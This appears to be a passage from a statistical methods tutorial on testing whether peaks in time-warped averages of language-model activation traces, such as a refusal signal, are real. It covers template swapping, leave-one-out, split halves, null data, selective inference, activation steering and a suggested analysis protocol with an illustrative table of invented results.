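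Comparing tokens works better than comparing template positions, because the same event can be at position 40 on one template and position 70 on another. The analyst can report, for example, that the pattern appeared on 27 of 30 templates. Since all 30 templates come from the same responses, this result doesn't mean the pattern has a 90% chance of being real.

Swapping templates exposes features that depend on one unusual template, such as a digression in the medoid or two events that a short template merges. It can miss a false peak that many templates produce. In the earlier pure-noise example, moving the template's peak from position 50 to position 20 moves the false peak too. But each trace's highest value is still aligned to the false peak, which still has a height of 2.51, so it would pass this test.

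### Leaving each response out

A template contains some of the noise from each response used to build it, so those responses match it better than they should. Even without alignment, a trace of pure noise has a correlation of about 1/√N with the mean of N traces that include it, or 0.18 for 32 traces. Its expected correlation with the mean of the other 31 is 0.

Leave-one-out comparison is standard in some brain research. *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* compares each listener's brain activity with the average of everyone else who heard the same story. This gives higher correlations than comparing listeners in pairs, because averaging removes noise. If pairs of traces correlate at 0.1, each trace correlates at about 0.28 with the mean of 31 others, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

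The analyst removes one response, builds the template from the others, aligns the removed response to it, and repeats this for every response in the group. The response has to be removed before the analyst chooses a starting template, because otherwise it might be the one chosen. For a group of 32, removing eight responses at a time reduces the number of templates from 32 to four. Each template has its own time axis, so the analyst should centre the warps before combining the results.

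Leave-one-out prevents a response from matching its own noise, but it doesn't remove template bias. Balanov and colleagues aligned noise images to a portrait of Einstein, and the average of the aligned images resembled him, although none of them contained the portrait. Even a left-out noise trace has an expected correlation above 0 with the template, because alignment gives it the best possible fit.

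### Comparing independent halves

Another test is to split the responses into two halves, build a template from each, and compare the two templates. Agreement means little if both halves start from the same template. For example, if an analyst aligns two sets of 25 noise traces to the same single peak, both averages have a false peak in the same place, and their correlation is about 0.63. With 2,500 traces in each half, the correlation is 0.99, so more data make the false result look more reliable.

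Cryo-electron microscopy has a strict version of this test, known as the gold standard. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* describes it as splitting the data in half at the start of the analysis and comparing the halves only after refinement. Researchers measure agreement with the Fourier shell correlation, which compares the two reconstructions separately at each level of detail. *Real space in cryo-EM* explains that the halves must stay separate because any noise that remains after one round becomes part of the target for the next, where it is indistinguishable from signal.

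Researchers disagree about how general this requirement is. Later papers cite a 2000 study by Grigorieff as proof that halves aligned to the same reference always overfit when the images are noisy enough. *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis* objects that Grigorieff showed the problem in only one experiment, with few, very noisy images, which doesn't establish a general rule. But a group of 32 noisy responses is close to those conditions.

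According to *RELION*, which describes a widely used program for microscopy reconstruction, half of the images usually give almost the same reference as the full set at the levels of detail that matter for alignment. With 32 responses, though, each half has only 16, and its template has 41% more noise than one built from all 32. The analyst can still build the final template from the whole group and use the halves only as a test.

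Two halves of a dataset can agree because they share an earlier step, even if each is reconstructed independently. Balanov and colleagues split images of pure noise into two halves and picked 100,000 supposed particles from each, using template matching, the pre-trained neural network Topaz, or random selection. They then reconstructed each half separately. The halves agreed strongly after template matching, somewhat less after Topaz, and hardly at all after random selection. Similarly, if an analyst first keeps only the responses that fit a refusal template, splitting them afterwards can't reveal the bias.

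With responses, the two finished templates may also differ in timing. If the halves of 25 noise traces are aligned to templates with peaks at positions 50 and 20, their averages have almost no correlation. Aligning the averages with each other brings the false peaks together and raises the correlation to about 0.63. It is safer to centre the warps in each half and compare the templates by relative progress, without aligning them again.

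The result also depends on which responses fall in each half, so the analyst should repeat the split, perhaps 50 times, with new starting templates. Even then, the test can't detect an error that the objective produces in both halves, such as the false kink in the heartbeat barycenters.

### Measuring a signal that the alignment did not use

An analyst can find the warps from one signal, apply them unchanged to another, and look for the peak there. The arm-movement study aligned the trials by arm speed and then examined the brain signals. *A Microclip Peripheral Nerve Interface (μcPNI) for Bioelectronic Interfacing with Small Nerves* aligned birdsong recordings to a template and applied the warping paths to nerve recordings. In both studies, the two signals came from different instruments, so measurement noise in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

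Two projections of the same activation vector don't have this advantage, because correlated noise can carry a false peak from one into the other, as in the previous example. Taking the projections from nearby layers doesn't solve the problem, because each layer adds to the previous layer's output and carries much of the same noise forward.

Structural biologists have a similar problem. *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions* explains that X-ray crystallographers typically set aside 5–10% of their measurements to test a model, but that cryo-electron microscopy data can be so strongly correlated that no random subset is independent of the rest. Leaving out 10% of the hidden dimensions could fail as a test if they are also strongly correlated with the others.

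Subtraction can remove some of the shared noise. If the noise in each signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between the two is 0.4, the analyst subtracts 0.4 times the aligned signal from the held-out signal. For Gaussian noise that is independent from token to token, the remaining noise is independent of the noise that guided the alignment, so the false peak disappears. But a real event of height 1 in both signals shrinks to 0.6. If the noise lasts for several tokens, the analyst also has to subtract the contribution of neighbouring tokens.

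*Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) describes another way to avoid shared noise. Breathing and head movement affect many parts of a brain scan at once, so the method compares one brain region in person A with a different region in person B. This works because both people receive the same stimulus at the same time. On a fixed axis, an analyst could likewise compare the refusal signal in one response with the hedging signal in another. After alignment to a template, however, both responses can have false peaks at the same position, and comparing across responses no longer helps.

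A label from the text, such as the position of the first refusal sentence, is a useful held-out signal because it doesn't come from another projection. The analyst should choose the held-out signal in advance, since a search through 4,096 dimensions would probably find one that peaks in the right place. If a search is necessary, it should use separate responses. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* similarly used 50 trials to order the neurons in its plot of neural activity and plotted the other 235.

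### Running the procedure on null data

Null data resemble the real responses but lack the shared event. The analyst runs the whole procedure on such data many times, including choosing the medoid, running the DBA rounds and finding the highest point in the average. The heights of these points form a null distribution, which shows how high a peak the procedure produces when there is no shared event.

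| Null data | Preserve | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each trace shifted by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the start | Shape of every event, correlation between nearby tokens | Shared timing |
| Phase-randomised traces | Mean, variance, strength of each frequency | Sharp events, differences between start and end |
| Responses to unrelated prompts | Real noise, typical openings and endings | Events specific to the prompt |

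Random shifts are common in brain research. *A versatile software package for inter-subject correlation based analyses of fMRI* uses them because ordinary tests assume independent values, but values at nearby times are correlated and each person appears in several pairs. *Channel-Specific Stimulus Sensitivity, Reliability, and Complementarity of Multimodal Wearable Sensing* combines 1,000 sets of shifts with leave-one-out correlations to test whether skin conductance changes at the same moments in people watching the same video.

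These studies compare signals on a fixed clock. If the analysis includes alignment, it can undo the shifts. In the earlier example with wrap-around shifts, an event of height 5 gives an aligned peak of 5.00, and would after any set of random shifts. The null peak would therefore be as high as the real one, so the test would miss the event.

Shifts are more useful for a held-out signal. The analyst finds the warps from the original refusal signal, shifts the hedging signal by a random amount in each response, and applies the warps to the shifted signal. This shows how high the hedging signal would peak if it were unrelated to refusal. But the shifts also break the correlation between the noise in the two signals, so this test can't rule out shared noise as the cause of a peak in the unshifted hedging signal.

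With several held-out components, the shift should be the same for all components of a response. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* shifts all the neurons in a trial together in this way, which keeps the relations between them. Its p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of null runs and k is the number that do at least as well as the real data. With its 500 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.002.

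Phase randomisation works better for aligned peaks. The analyst splits each trace into waves of different frequencies, keeps their strengths, gives them random phases and adds them back together. This keeps slow noise slow but spreads a sharp event over the whole trace. For activation vectors, adding the same random phase to every component at a given frequency also preserves the correlations between components.

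In the example with 50 traces of 100 positions, phase randomisation gives approximately these null peaks, with a standard deviation of about 0.06:

| Height of the real event | Aligned peak | Null peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.85 |

The test can't detect an event of height 1, but it would usually detect one of height 2 and almost always one of height 3. Phase randomisation keeps the event's contribution to the variance, so the null peak rises with the event's height and the test is slightly too conservative.

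Phase-randomised traces have the same statistical properties from start to finish, unlike real responses. If every response has a burst of activity in its last few tokens, comparing them with phase-randomised traces may produce a significant peak that has nothing to do with the prompt. Responses to unrelated prompts also contain such bursts, so using them for the comparison instead tests whether the peak is specific to this prompt.

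The analyst could collect one response to each of 500 unrelated prompts and repeatedly draw null groups of 32 responses with roughly the same lengths as those in the real group. The prompts must not invite the event being tested. For example, a null group with many refusals would hide a real refusal peak. The prompts are unrelated because responses on one narrow topic might share some other event.

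### Statistical tests after choosing a reference

Selective inference corrects a p-value for choices that depend on the data. It compares the observed result only with hypothetical data that would have led to the same choice. Suppose an analyst picks the highest of 100 standard normal noise values, and the top two are 2.5 and 2.1. An ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.0062, the chance that a single such value exceeds 2.5. But the analyst would have picked this value only if it exceeded 2.1, which has a probability of 0.0179. The selective p-value is therefore 0.0062/0.0179, or 0.35.

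*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a medoid reference. The model divides an image of a tissue slide into patches and scores each patch for its importance to a cancer diagnosis. For each high-scoring patch, the method finds the most similar patches of normal tissue and uses their medoid as the reference. It then tests whether the high-scoring patch differs from the medoid by more than noise would explain.

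If both patches had been fixed in advance, the distance between them, divided by √2 times the noise's standard deviation, would follow a chi distribution, the distribution of the length of a vector of independent standard normal values. The selective test changes this distribution in three steps:

1. Keep the direction of the difference between the patches and all unrelated parts of the data fixed, so that only the distance can vary.
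2. Find every distance at which the model would still select the same patch and the method would still choose the same medoid.
3. Restrict the chi distribution to those distances, and calculate the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one.

An ordinary p-value can be too large or too small. Choosing a reference close to the patch makes the distance smaller, so the ordinary p-value tends to be too large. This effect dominated in most of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations. When they tested only normal patches with scores above the 99.99th percentile, the ordinary p-value was too small and gave far too many false positives. A peak in an aligned average resembles the case with only high-scoring patches, because the alignment also picks tokens for their extreme values.

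On real slides, the selective test found a significant difference for 3.7% of 297 high-scoring patches from normal slides and 57% of 1,962 from tumour slides. With a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible choices, the corresponding figures were 0% and 11.7%.

The choice of warping path needs a correction too. Duy and Takeuchi (2022), in *Statistical Inference for the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*, test whether the distance between two noisy series is larger than a threshold, conditioning on the path that DTW found and on which series is higher at each matched pair. In one simulation with 1,200 repetitions and a 5% significance level, they compared normal series with a normal reference:

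| Test | False positives |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80% |
| Data splitting | 12% |
| Selective | 4% |

The ordinary test fails partly because it adds up absolute differences but treats the total as if positive and negative differences could cancel. Ten independent differences with a standard deviation of 1 have absolute values that add up to about 8. The sum of the signed differences would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 3.2, so pure noise would look significant.

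Both methods assume Gaussian noise of known size, which is hard to justify for activations. Hashimoto and colleagues correct for the medoid but use no time warps, while Duy and Takeuchi correct for the warping path but treat the reference as fixed. Neither method covers DBA or the search for the highest peak, so null runs of the whole procedure are more practical for now.

### Steering at aligned moments

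A causal test changes the activations at a particular moment and checks whether the output changes. He et al. ran such a test with the directions that PAIR had learned for each slot of relative progress. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a response, they added the current slot's direction to the model's activation whenever that activation's score fell below the lower quartile of scores from correct training responses. They added more of the direction when the score was lower, up to a limit.

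| Steering | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.3% | 42.0% | 74.6% |
| First slot only | 83.3% | 47.3% | 76.0% |
| All slots | 84.6% | 47.3% | 76.0% |

Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, although the gain on BBH was tiny. The BBH percentages are consistent with steering correcting 11 wrong answers and making 10 correct ones wrong in a test set of 75 questions. The balance was much better on GSM8K, where steering corrected 38.7% of wrong answers and turned 3.3% of correct ones wrong.

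These results are more direct evidence for the learned directions than for the alignment. Steering in the first slot alone gave the same accuracy as steering in all slots on MATH and BBH, and most of the gain on GSM8K. PAIR always puts a response's first step in the first slot, as counting steps would, so the alignment makes little difference where steering has most of its effect. Steering only in the last slot had no effect on GSM8K or MATH and slightly lowered accuracy on BBH.

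He and colleagues report no steering with random directions or with directions learned from unaligned steps. To test the alignment, an analyst could learn one set of directions by PAIR slot and another by step number, then apply both at the same strength. To test the template's timing, the analyst could apply one direction at the moment the template identifies in each response, then compare that with applying it a fixed number of tokens from the start. If both change the output equally often, the template's timing has no advantage over the fixed position.

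### A protocol for 32 responses to one prompt

Suppose the responses have about 300 tokens each and the signal is a single projection. The analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Before aligning anything, write down the signal, template method, band, held-out signal and definition of a peak.
2. Plot the unaligned average by token number and by relative progress, with the number of responses at each point.
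3. Find the medoid, run ten rounds of DBA from it, and average the aligned responses. Trace the peak back to the tokens in each response and read the text there.
4. Swap the template, using ten starts and three lengths.
5. Repeat the analysis with eight responses left out at a time.
6. Split the group into two sets of 16, with separate starting templates, and repeat this 50 times.
7. Apply the original warps to the held-out signal, and measure the noise correlation between the two signals away from the event.
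8. Run step 3 on 199 groups of responses to unrelated prompts and on 199 phase-randomised versions of the real group.

The null runs take the most computing. Each needs 496 alignments to find the medoid and 320 for DBA, so 398 runs need about 325,000 alignments, or 29 billion table cells without a band. This is feasible for a single projection, and a band would reduce the number of cells.

The table shows what to report, with invented results:

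| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Template source | DBA from the medoid, 310 positions, 10 rounds |
| Warp size at the peak | Median shift 7% of response length, largest 31% |
| Unaligned average | Highest point 0.4, by relative progress |
| Aligned average | Peak 1.9, with the event visible in 21 of 32 responses |
| Null peak, unrelated prompts | Median 1.5, 95th percentile 1.7, p = 0.01 |
| Null peak, phase-randomised | Median 1.4, 95th percentile 1.6, p = 0.005 |
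| Template swap | Same tokens under the peak on 27 of 30 templates |
| Left-out responses | Peak 1.7 |
| Split halves | Peak at a similar relative position in 44 of 50 splits |
| Held-out signal | Peak 0.8, noise correlation 0.1 |

In this example, alignment raises the peak from 0.4 to 1.9, but unrelated responses also reach 1.5 when aligned, so only the 0.4 difference is evidence of an event specific to the prompt. The analyst should also report the warp sizes in the null groups. If their median shift is also 7%, the real responses needed as much warping as responses with no event in common.
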